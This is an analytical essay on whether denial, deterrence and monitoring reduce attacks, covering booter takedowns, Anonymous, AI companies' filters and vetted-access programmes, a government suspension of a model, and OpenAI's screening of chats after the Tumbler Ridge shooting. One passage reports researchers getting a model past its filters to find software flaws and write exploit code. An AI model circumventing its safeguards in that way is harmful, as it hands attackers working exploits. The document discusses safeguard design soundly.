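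Many customers had believed that booters were legal or that nobody enforced the law, and a warning can correct that belief without punishing anyone. A former operator told the interviewers that he had quit after American police emailed him a warning, and he thought many people would take such a message as a second chance. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the researchers who studied the later takedowns, argues that even short disruptions are worthwhile around school holidays and Christmas. It also describes reducing booters to a niche service for committed criminals as a win. That would mean fewer attacks, but the remaining attackers would be harder to deter.

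### Operation Payback

A decade earlier, the same kind of attack had been a form of protest. Anonymous was a movement of activists and pranksters with no formal membership. Thousands of its supporters would use their own computers to overload a website together, in what Collier and colleagues describe as a "digital sit-in".

The movement's best-known campaign, Operation Payback, began in September 2010 in retaliation for copyright enforcement. An Indian company, Aiplex Software, had said it attacked file-sharing websites that ignored film studios' complaints. Supporters of Anonymous attacked Aiplex and then the trade associations of the American film and music industries.

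That December the campaign shifted to a more popular cause. WikiLeaks had begun to publish secret American diplomatic cables, and PayPal, MasterCard and Visa stopped processing donations to it. In retaliation, supporters of Anonymous took MasterCard's and Visa's public websites offline for several hours, although card payments largely continued.

Attempts to identify the participants provoked further attacks. When Dutch police arrested a 16-year-old that week, others attacked the websites of the Dutch police and prosecutors, much as attackers seem to have done after the Webstresser arrests in 2018. In February 2011 the head of HBGary Federal, an American security company, said he had identified leading members of Anonymous. Hackers broke into the company's systems and published tens of thousands of its emails.

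PayPal had also closed accounts that booters used to collect payments, a measure roughly comparable to its block on WikiLeaks, but booter customers do not seem to have organised anything like Operation Payback. At one large booter, vDOS, only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. The difference probably lies in how people saw the two decisions. Hardly anyone would argue that a company must process payments for illegal attacks. But no court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime, and its supporters saw the payment block as censorship by private companies under political pressure.

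No one can say how many attackers the payment block created. The Cambridge decoy network that recorded later booter attacks did not start until 2014, and some who joined in that December had already taken part in the campaign against the film and music industries. A few participants who controlled networks of hijacked computers also supplied much of the traffic, so the strength of an attack is a poor measure of how many people were behind it.

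Most of the volunteers did nothing worse than help keep a website offline for a few hours. But several of the hackers who had broken into HBGary Federal went on to form LulzSec, a small group that stole data from companies and police agencies in 2011. They already had the skills and had broken the law before, so the payment block did not make them criminals, though the campaign had brought some of them together. The police identified the group's leader that June and persuaded him to inform on the others, and within a year they had arrested most of its core members.

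## Limits on who may use the strongest AI models

When police seize a booter, every customer loses the service. The companies that run the strongest AI models can be more selective, because each request passes through computers they control. They can refuse one question and answer the next, or give a hospital's security team access to a model that stays closed to others. By late 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used several such limits together, and the US government had begun to impose its own. Almost all of these limits work by denying people answers or access, and most of the people they affect don't intend to harm anyone.

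### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable Claude model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider than for any earlier model and expected it to frustrate users.

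When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter blocks far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter stops 99% of those requests and 1% of all others. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests for each one from an attacker. That ratio makes the filter heavy-handed, although each person affected only loses an answer or gets a worse one.

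The limits affected people with biology questions most. At launch, Anthropic diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a change in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

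AI researchers objected sharply to another limit because Anthropic didn't show users when it applied. The limit restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Tyler's work on procedural justice would predict the anger, since people can't contest a decision they don't know about.

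### Identity checks and vetted access

Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says an outside company, Persona, holds the images. People who fail can retry and then contact Anthropic, and banned users can fill in an appeal form. An identity check is mainly a form of denial, but it may also deter, because the police can more easily find an attacker who has shown a passport. The check burdens people who have no accepted document or don't want to hand one over.

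Vetted access programs loosen the filters for people whose work requires it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for security work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers tasks such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. The middle tier adds authorised break-in tests and is open only to organisations, each with up to 75 users. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government.

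The entry requirements favour established firms. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation must show that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for clients. Anthropic aims to decide in two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, though high demand has slowed those reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

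OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, and only Red relaxes refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models. Independent security researchers therefore have to use that model with the same filters as everybody else. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only selected institutions with service agreements, and the company concedes there that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

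Applicants whom OpenAI rejects for Daybreak have little recourse. OpenAI tells them that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. When OpenAI removed some people's access through its own technical error, it apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. In a post on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI kept refusing them after a successful identity check and that support could not escalate the case. Anthropic's programme had accepted the researcher instantly. A single post cannot show how common such refusals are, but it is consistent with OpenAI's written policy.

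Some of the inconvenience serves to make stolen or resold accounts less useful. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key, and Anthropic makes organisations replace the digital keys that connect their software to its models at least every seven days.

### Models held back from the public

A developer can also choose not to release a model. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the models' abilities. The company also delayed its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).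 In the essay that announced these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

A pause keeps every potential user from using the model, including people who would have used it to fix software flaws, and they have nobody to appeal to. But it treats all members of the public alike and takes away nothing they already had, so it probably provokes people less than withdrawing a model they have started to use.

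### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government did withdraw such a model. President Trump had already signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs the director of the National Security Agency to decide, with the help of classified tests, which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. It also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is the part that relies on deterrence.

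Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small number of partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer three days after the launch.

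The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

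If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal prevented almost nothing, because an attacker could have done the same task with another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Officials also had to act before anyone knew how far the bypass reached, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. A short suspension is reasonable if there is a real chance that attackers can misuse such a model. But that risk was also a reason to tell Anthropic what the problem was.

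Critics focused on the procedure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and suggested it could have been a way to hurt a company the administration disliked. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

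The withdrawal also put pressure on other developers to comply with nominally voluntary requests. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials agreed. The think tank opposes much of the administration's policy but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries mainly that officials could use secret rules to favour friendly companies or a political party.

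Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing for information about the framework. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without a statute.

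The table compares the limits by who pays for them and what a person who objects can do.

| Limit | Who bears most of the cost | Appeal | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | People with harmless questions on sensitive subjects | Complaint to the company | Denial |
| Identity checks | People without accepted ID, or unwilling to show it | Retries and a contact form at Anthropic | Denial, some deterrence |
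| Vetted access | Independent researchers and new firms | Reapplication, without a right to reasons at OpenAI | Denial |
| Paused release | Everyone who would have used the model | None | Denial |
| Forced withdrawal | All users and the developer | None for users under the June order | Denial |
| Priority for prosecution | People accused of AI-aided hacking | The courts | Deterrence |

### Whether being refused makes anyone want to attack

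The psychological theory closest to this question is reactance, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. According to the theory, people who lose a freedom feel an urge to recover it, and may come to want the forbidden thing more and resent whoever took the freedom away. Someone whom a chatbot refuses might therefore try to get an answer by rephrasing the question, complaining or moving to a competitor. But the theory gives no reason to expect that someone who only wanted help with a biology question would start wanting to hurt people.

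No published study appears to measure whether limits on AI change anyone's willingness to do harm. User studies of refusals typically measure how frustrated people felt or which reply they preferred, and laboratory experiments on reactance usually measure anger and the appeal of the forbidden option. No one seems to have surveyed the security researchers or biologists excluded from these programmes about hostile intentions. The evidence is mainly complaints, and the people complaining about Fable 5 wanted the company to change its product.

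A survey would struggle to establish whether losing access turns people into attackers. Even if 10,000 people who had lost access all truthfully said they would never attack anyone, the true share of new attackers could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% level of confidence, or 30,000 people among 100 million users. Nothing suggests that the number is anywhere near that high, but a survey of that size could not rule it out.

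Researchers could learn more from sudden changes. The June withdrawal took a model away from a huge number of people on a single evening, and the August update removed most of the biology blocks. Researchers could compare threats or hostile messages from affected and unaffected users before and after each date, which would at least show whether limits produce anger that goes beyond complaints. This would still measure hostility more than intent, and the effects of news coverage would be hard to separate from those of losing access.

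The excluded researchers deserve particular attention because they already have dangerous skills. Growth of 25% in the number of attackers would cancel a 20% cut in successful attacks, but if each new attacker were ten times as dangerous as the average existing one, growth of 2.5% would be enough. There is no evidence that any excluded researcher has turned to crime over a refusal.

A more likely loss is cooperation from outside researchers. Anthropic asks them to report ways past Fable 5's filters so that it can fix them, much as the police rely on tips from people close to a plotter. Researchers who feel that a company has treated them unfairly may not report what they find. The June withdrawal may also have made some people hesitate, because a report about a narrow bypass led to every customer losing the model. Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others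 to make responses to such reports more proportionate. The scale would grade a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

### Switching to another model

These limits are more likely to displace misuse than to provoke a backlash. Someone a company turns away could switch to a cheap open-weight model or buy resold access to a commercial one, much as some booter customers seem to have moved to surviving services after a takedown. Restricting the strongest model also does little to limit attackers whose tasks an ordinary model can handle.

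The effect of a limit therefore depends on how many attackers have a good substitute:

overall cut = share who cannot switch × cut in success for those people

If a limit halves the success rate of the attackers it reaches, but 60% of attackers can switch to an open-weight model at no loss, the overall success rate falls by 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Having 25% more attackers would then bring the number of successful attacks back to its original level. The next table gives the break-even backlash for other illustrative combinations.

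| Share of attackers who can switch at no loss | Limit halves success for the rest | Limit cuts success by 90% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 900% |
| 60% | 25% | 56% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% |

Making a limit stricter helps little when substitutes are common. If 60% of attackers could switch to the open-weight model without losing any success, even a perfect barrier would cut attacks by only 40%, and 67% growth in the number of attackers would cancel that reduction. Switchers often do lose some success, though. If they kept only 70% of their former success rate, a limit that halved success for the others would cut attacks by 38%. The number of attackers would then have to grow by 61% to cancel the reduction, compared with 25% if switchers lost nothing.

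The share of people who can switch to another model depends on the task. By Anthropic's account, it was close to 100% for the narrow task in the Amazon report, because weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. For an attack that only the newest model makes possible, the share is close to zero until a comparable open-weight model appears.

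Limits on the newest models thus mainly delay misuse. Suppose a new model would allow ten successful attacks a month, and a limit stops nine of them until an open-weight model with the same abilities appears six months later. Over two years there would be 186 successful attacks instead of 240, a cut of 22.5%. If the limit also increased the number of attackers by 29% for the whole two years, the benefit would disappear. Had the limit kept working throughout, it would take a 900% increase to cancel the benefit. The delay helps more if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the new model can find, which is one reason to give security teams access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

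The government cannot easily restrict open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can work against these models only at certain chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government little legal room to regulate them. Officials can, however, withdraw a company's hosted model within hours, so the easiest models to restrict are the ones that already have filters and records of who used them.

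### The case for strict limits

Strict limits look most justified when an AI model would make a willing but incapable attacker capable. Suppose 100 people want to cause a disaster, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without help and a 5% chance with an unrestricted model. With these invented numbers, unrestricted access raises the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 5. A limit that removed the whole advantage would cut expected successes by 98%, and the pool would have to grow from 100 to 5,000 people to cancel that reduction. Nothing in the evidence suggests that refusing questions and checking passports would anger enough people to enlarge the pool that much.

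If the limit did anger someone into wanting to carry out an attack, that person would also be subject to it. Internment and bombing, by contrast, gave people a motive while leaving the means of attack largely within reach. A rejected user who became violent could still choose a weapon that has nothing to do with AI, as McVeigh did. But the limit would make it harder for both existing and new attackers to cause pandemics and other harms that only a few experts can cause now.

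Published risk models support the emphasis on ability, within their assumptions. In the model of nine cybersecurity scenarios, a safeguard that lowers attackers' success rate reduces the estimated risk even if they remain just as motivated. The 2025 safety case for biological misuse holds the number of attempts constant. Letting that number rise as safeguards become stricter would test how much backlash the conclusion could withstand. Nobody has measured such a rise, so the test would need to cover a range of values. For a strong safeguard with no good substitute, most of the benefit would remain even if attempts doubled, since a safeguard that cut the success rate by 90% would still reduce successful attacks by 80%.

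Defenders of strict limits can also point out that limits that prove too strict can be loosened quickly. Anthropic removed most of its biology blocks within two months and restored Fable 5 within three weeks, whereas nobody can recall a released pathogen or, in practice, a published set of model weights. It is therefore reasonable to start with a wide safety margin and narrow it as testing improves. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where an ordinary model may be enough for some attacks and the same filters slow down the people repairing the damage. An organisation that cannot get a strong model to check its own software may stay vulnerable to an attacker with a weaker one.

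Some measures in the June order avoid this problem. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better defensive tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Repairing a hospital's software makes an attack on it less likely to succeed, whichever model the attacker uses, without taking away anyone's access to a model.

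## Monitoring AI users and reporting them to the police

Filters and identity checks hinder only an attacker who needs the model's help. Someone who has a gun at home may not need that help, but may still tell a chatbot about plans to use the gun. The company then has a record of those conversations and can warn the police, but it has to search everyone else's conversations to find them.

### How OpenAI screens conversations

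OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for violence in ChatGPT conversations. Software first scans them using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching against known harmful files. A trained reviewer then reads each flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for fuller investigation, which few cases reach. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

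OpenAI directs suicidal users to crisis lines and does not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but the parent can't read the chats.

AI companies usually ban hackers and propagandists and describe them in published threat reports. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic said it had banned accounts that it linked to a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, notified the targets and worked with the authorities.

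Police can also ask a company for data about someone they are already investigating. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 content requests, 224 requests for other account data and 10 emergency requests for the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of those 75 content requests but only one of the 10 emergency requests.

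### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school before shooting herself.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan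 Solomon, that the company closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

She kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had published her name. The day after the shooting, OpenAI representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials and did not mention the banned account, according to the province, as reported in Seek Your Sounds. They asked for a contact at the RCMP a day later.

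Accounts differ on who made the decision in June 2025. Survivors and victims' families allege in lawsuits that the safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it. Some of them allege that the decision rested with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. The provincial government alleges in its own lawsuit that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was among the leaders who overruled the staff. The suit relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

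Outsiders cannot easily check either version. The provincial attorney general complained that OpenAI would not hand over the conversations (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A journalist published some of them in September, and the federal government said they raised "serious questions" about the company (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

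Even if OpenAI applied its rule correctly, the rule was poorly suited to this case. Monitoring is most useful when it gives early warning, but a rule that requires an attack to be imminent excludes early warnings almost by definition. In June 2025 the shooting was eight months away. US prosecutors say she began discussing the preparations with an alleged accomplice that November.

### Whether a call to the police would have prevented it

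British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have done so, but the police already knew a good deal about the attacker. They had answered several mental health calls, most recently in the spring of 2025, and she had been hospitalized more than once under the province's mental health law. Within the previous two years, officers had also taken guns from the home, then returned them after the owner petitioned.

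Added to that history, a report of violent fantasies could have persuaded the police to keep guns out of the house. That may or may not have disarmed her. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon used at the school, but a court filing in November alleged that the RCMP had seized the gun and returned it. Another visit could also have gone badly, since the FBI said she had become angrier and more suicidal after an earlier stay in an institution.

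A 30-year-old man in Washington state may have had a much clearer warning. Prosecutors have charged him with conspiracy, alleging that she discussed the attack with him for weeks and that he tried to talk her out of it but never contacted the police. As with the Fortiers before the Oklahoma City bombing, a tip from a friend would have been far more specific than a flagged chat.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

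In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said that if OpenAI found the same account now, it would refer it to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts were helping to assess difficult cases, and reviewers no longer needed a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and said it would get better at detecting banned users who return.

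O'Leary wrote that work on new criteria had begun "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed and did not get an answer. If OpenAI adopted the new rules before February, it could have rechecked old bans and perhaps found this one in time.

In March Solomon asked OpenAI to recheck every message flagged in the past year (Osman (2026), *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He later said OpenAI had agreed to apply its new standards to old cases, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Canada's AI safety institute then gained access to the company's protocols and began a report on them (iNFOnews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). The government pressured OpenAI into all this by warning that it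 would regulate if the company did not change.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarises further measures that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. The company also said it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September. It did not break down the outcomes or give an earlier figure for comparison.

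### Chat records in other cases

Police have usually found the chats after the violence. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, investigators learned that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. According to Futurism, Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University that April, had asked it how the country would react to a shooting, along with practical questions about his weapon and ammunition. Such records are good evidence of planning, but they don't show that the chatbot caused it. A threat-assessment practitioner interviewed by Mother Jones (2026) made the same point, although several others warned that chatbots can speed up violent thinking and planning.

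Cases in which a chat led the police to someone before any attack are harder to judge. OpenAI's October post links to two news stories about referrals that the company says made a difference. In Florida in 2025, a 13-year-old used a school computer to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in class. Monitoring software alerted the school, and deputies arrested him. He said he had been "trolling" a friend who annoyed him. Nobody can know whether the arrest prevented anything, and the same is true of most plots that the police interrupt early.

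### False alarms among 1.2 billion users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose one in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning an attack. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 108 planners and about 120,000 innocent people. These rates are assumptions, and so are the table's rates for human reviewers, who correctly pass on 80% of the planners they see.

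| Stage | Planners | Innocent people | Planners as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 108 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Referred, if reviewers wrongly pass on 1% | 86 | 1,200 | 1 in 15 |
| Referred, if reviewers wrongly pass on 0.1% | 86 | 120 | 2 in 5 |

Sending police to everyone the software flagged would be indefensible, because they would visit more than 1,100 innocent people for each planner. If human reviewers checked the flags first and wrongly referred 1% of the innocent people, police would visit 14 innocent people for each planner, which many people would accept to prevent a school shooting. However, the reviewers would also miss 22 of the 108 planners the software had found.

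OpenAI actually made just over 200 referrals in three months, or about one for every six million weekly users. That is far fewer than the roughly 1,300 in the third row, so OpenAI's software and reviewers together must be more selective than those assumptions imply. They may not be more accurate, because the 200 may include threats against a single person, and a strict threshold could miss most planners, as OpenAI's missed one in June 2025.

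The table overstates how much reviewers help because it treats their mistakes as independent of the software's, even though both read the same words. Both the classifier and the reviewer may mistake a novelist's realistic draft of a school shooting for a real threat. Reviewers improve on the software mainly when they have other information, such as months of earlier chats or a list of real classmates.

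Reviewers also need time. If the software produced 120,000 flags a week and each took ten minutes to read, the company would need 500 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Tired reviewers with a backlog will miss more real threats and report more harmless users, and a warning that waits in a queue for two weeks may arrive after the attack.

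### What threat assessment adds

Threat assessment means working out whether someone who has alarmed other people is moving towards violence. A 2002 study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education found that in 81% of 37 school attacks, at least one other person had known what the attacker was thinking or planning. It is therefore reasonable to expect some attackers to reveal their intentions to a chatbot.

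Another lesson from the same tradition is not to read too much into dark talk, since most people who make threats never carry them out. After Tumbler Ridge, researchers at GNET, a network that studies extremism online, examined internet communities that admire mass killers, where some members praised the shooter. They stress that interest in such material does not mean someone will become violent, and that many members are at greater risk of harming themselves. A classifier trained to detect fascination with massacres would flag many of these people, and sending armed officers to the door of someone suicidal could be dangerous.

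How institutions respond to a threat seems to matter as much as spotting it. The psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues ran a randomised trial in 40 Virginia schools, half of which trained staff to assess threats before deciding on a response. Pupils who made threats in those schools had about four times the odds of receiving counselling, and about a third of the odds of a long suspension, as those in the other schools. Attacks are so rare that a trial of this size can't show whether the training prevented any. But it does show that institutions can respond to threats in a way defiance theory would favour, without relying mainly on punishment.

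An AI company is badly placed to do this. A school knows the pupil, can call the parents and can keep checking for months. OpenAI usually has little besides the chats, and its main options are to do nothing, close the account or call the police. It was working on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify if the user may need support. This would give OpenAI a milder option, but only for people who sign up.

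### People who stop talking

According to Al-Sibai, many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police. Nothing in the reaction suggests that anyone became violent. A more likely danger is that troubled people will stop confiding in a chatbot that might have calmed them or sent them to a doctor.

Psychotherapists have faced this problem for half a century. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. He stopped therapy and two months later killed Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten, and many other states adopted similar rules.

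In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards used the different dates at which states introduced those rules to estimate that laws requiring a warning increased homicides by 5%. He suggests that patients may have kept quiet or avoided treatment, and that therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is net of any lives the warnings saved, so it implies that a measure against violence caused more of it without angering anyone. But 5% of American homicides in the early 1990s was about a thousand deaths a year, which seems a lot for a rule that concerned only people in treatment. States that passed such laws may also have differed in other ways.

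A 1997 experiment by Carol Ford and her colleagues has a stronger design but a weaker outcome measure, since it recorded only what students said they would do. Ford's team randomly assigned 562 American high-school students to hear recordings of a doctor's appointment with different promises of confidentiality. Among those promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would return to the doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard the doctor mention exceptions.

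Neither result applies directly to chatbots, because people may expect less confidentiality from a company than from a doctor, or may forget that anyone could be reading. Safety is also not the only reason people read chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. Users who learn this may share less even if they have never thought about the police.

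No published study seems to have measured whether the threat of referral makes people less willing to discuss violent thoughts with an AI. OpenAI could look for a change in such conversations after August 2025 or after Tumbler Ridge, though news coverage would also have affected what people talked about. Its plan to end chats in which a user fixates on violence carries a similar risk. Ending the chat stops the model from reinforcing an obsession, but the user can no longer talk about it there, and the company can no longer see what someone it was worried about is saying.

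### How large an effect would cancel the benefit

Suppose the police stop half of the 86 planners reported to them in the third row of the table. That prevents 43 of 120 attacks, a cut of 36%, so the break-even backlash is 56%, or about 67 new attackers. If all 67 came from the 1,200 people visited by mistake, one in 18 of those people would have to become a would-be mass killer. That is very unlikely, even though a police visit can humiliate an innocent person.

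Silence could do the damage more easily because it can affect every user. Sixty-seven people is one in 18 million of OpenAI's weekly users, an effect too small for any survey to detect. But an equally small effect could count in the chatbot's favour, if even a few people each year leave a conversation less willing to hurt someone.

### Moving to unmonitored tools

A planner who knows that ChatGPT is monitored can run an open-weight model instead, so no company has a record to report. If 60% of planners switched, monitoring would cut attacks by 14% instead of 36%, and about 20 new attackers would be enough to cancel that reduction. Most innocent users would stay on ChatGPT, so nearly all of the false alarms would remain.

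Professional misusers already spread their work across models and platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banned groups that seemed to be using several AI models, and the February 2026 edition reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. The groups in both reports were mostly scammers, hackers and propagandists, who have more practice at avoiding detection than a teenager in distress.

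After her ban from ChatGPT, the shooter in Tumbler Ridge opened another account, which took no sophistication. She also joined a forum devoted to videos of killings. The messages about preparations that prosecutors cite were on Discord, a chat service. She still used monitored tools, but the evidence was now scattered among several companies, each of which could see only part of it.

Her case also shows a weakness of closing an account without telling anyone. A ban does little to stop a person who already has access to guns. The user learns that someone has noticed, and the company loses the conversation it was watching. OpenAI would have learned more by keeping the account open and reading it closely, though secretly watching a customer for months is much closer to police surveillance than to content moderation.

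### The dispute over the threshold

Families and survivors want companies to report more. They filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in April 2026 and 30 more in September, according to Edelson, the law firm that represents them. In the newer complaints, they accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Altman has said he is "deeply sorry" that OpenAI did not alert the police. DW reported that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". British Columbia wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

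OpenAI defended its high threshold for reporting users by arguing that reporting too readily can also do harm. After the shooting, it told reporters that an unexpected police visit can distress the account holder, according to Seek Your Sounds. The company has since lowered its threshold, so it evidently no longer thinks the old one was right.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that companies should be more open about how they handle dangerous conversations, rather than have a duty to report more of them. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the same university, points out that the shooter kept using ChatGPT through various accounts after her suspension. Enforcing the suspension better would not have required sending anyone's chats to the police.

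The RCMP has confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack. Police forces want early warnings, and their requests for the content of chats nearly doubled in six months. But they also have to respond to whatever the companies send. They could manage 1,200 unfounded referrals a quarter spread over many countries, but 100,000 would take officers away from better leads.

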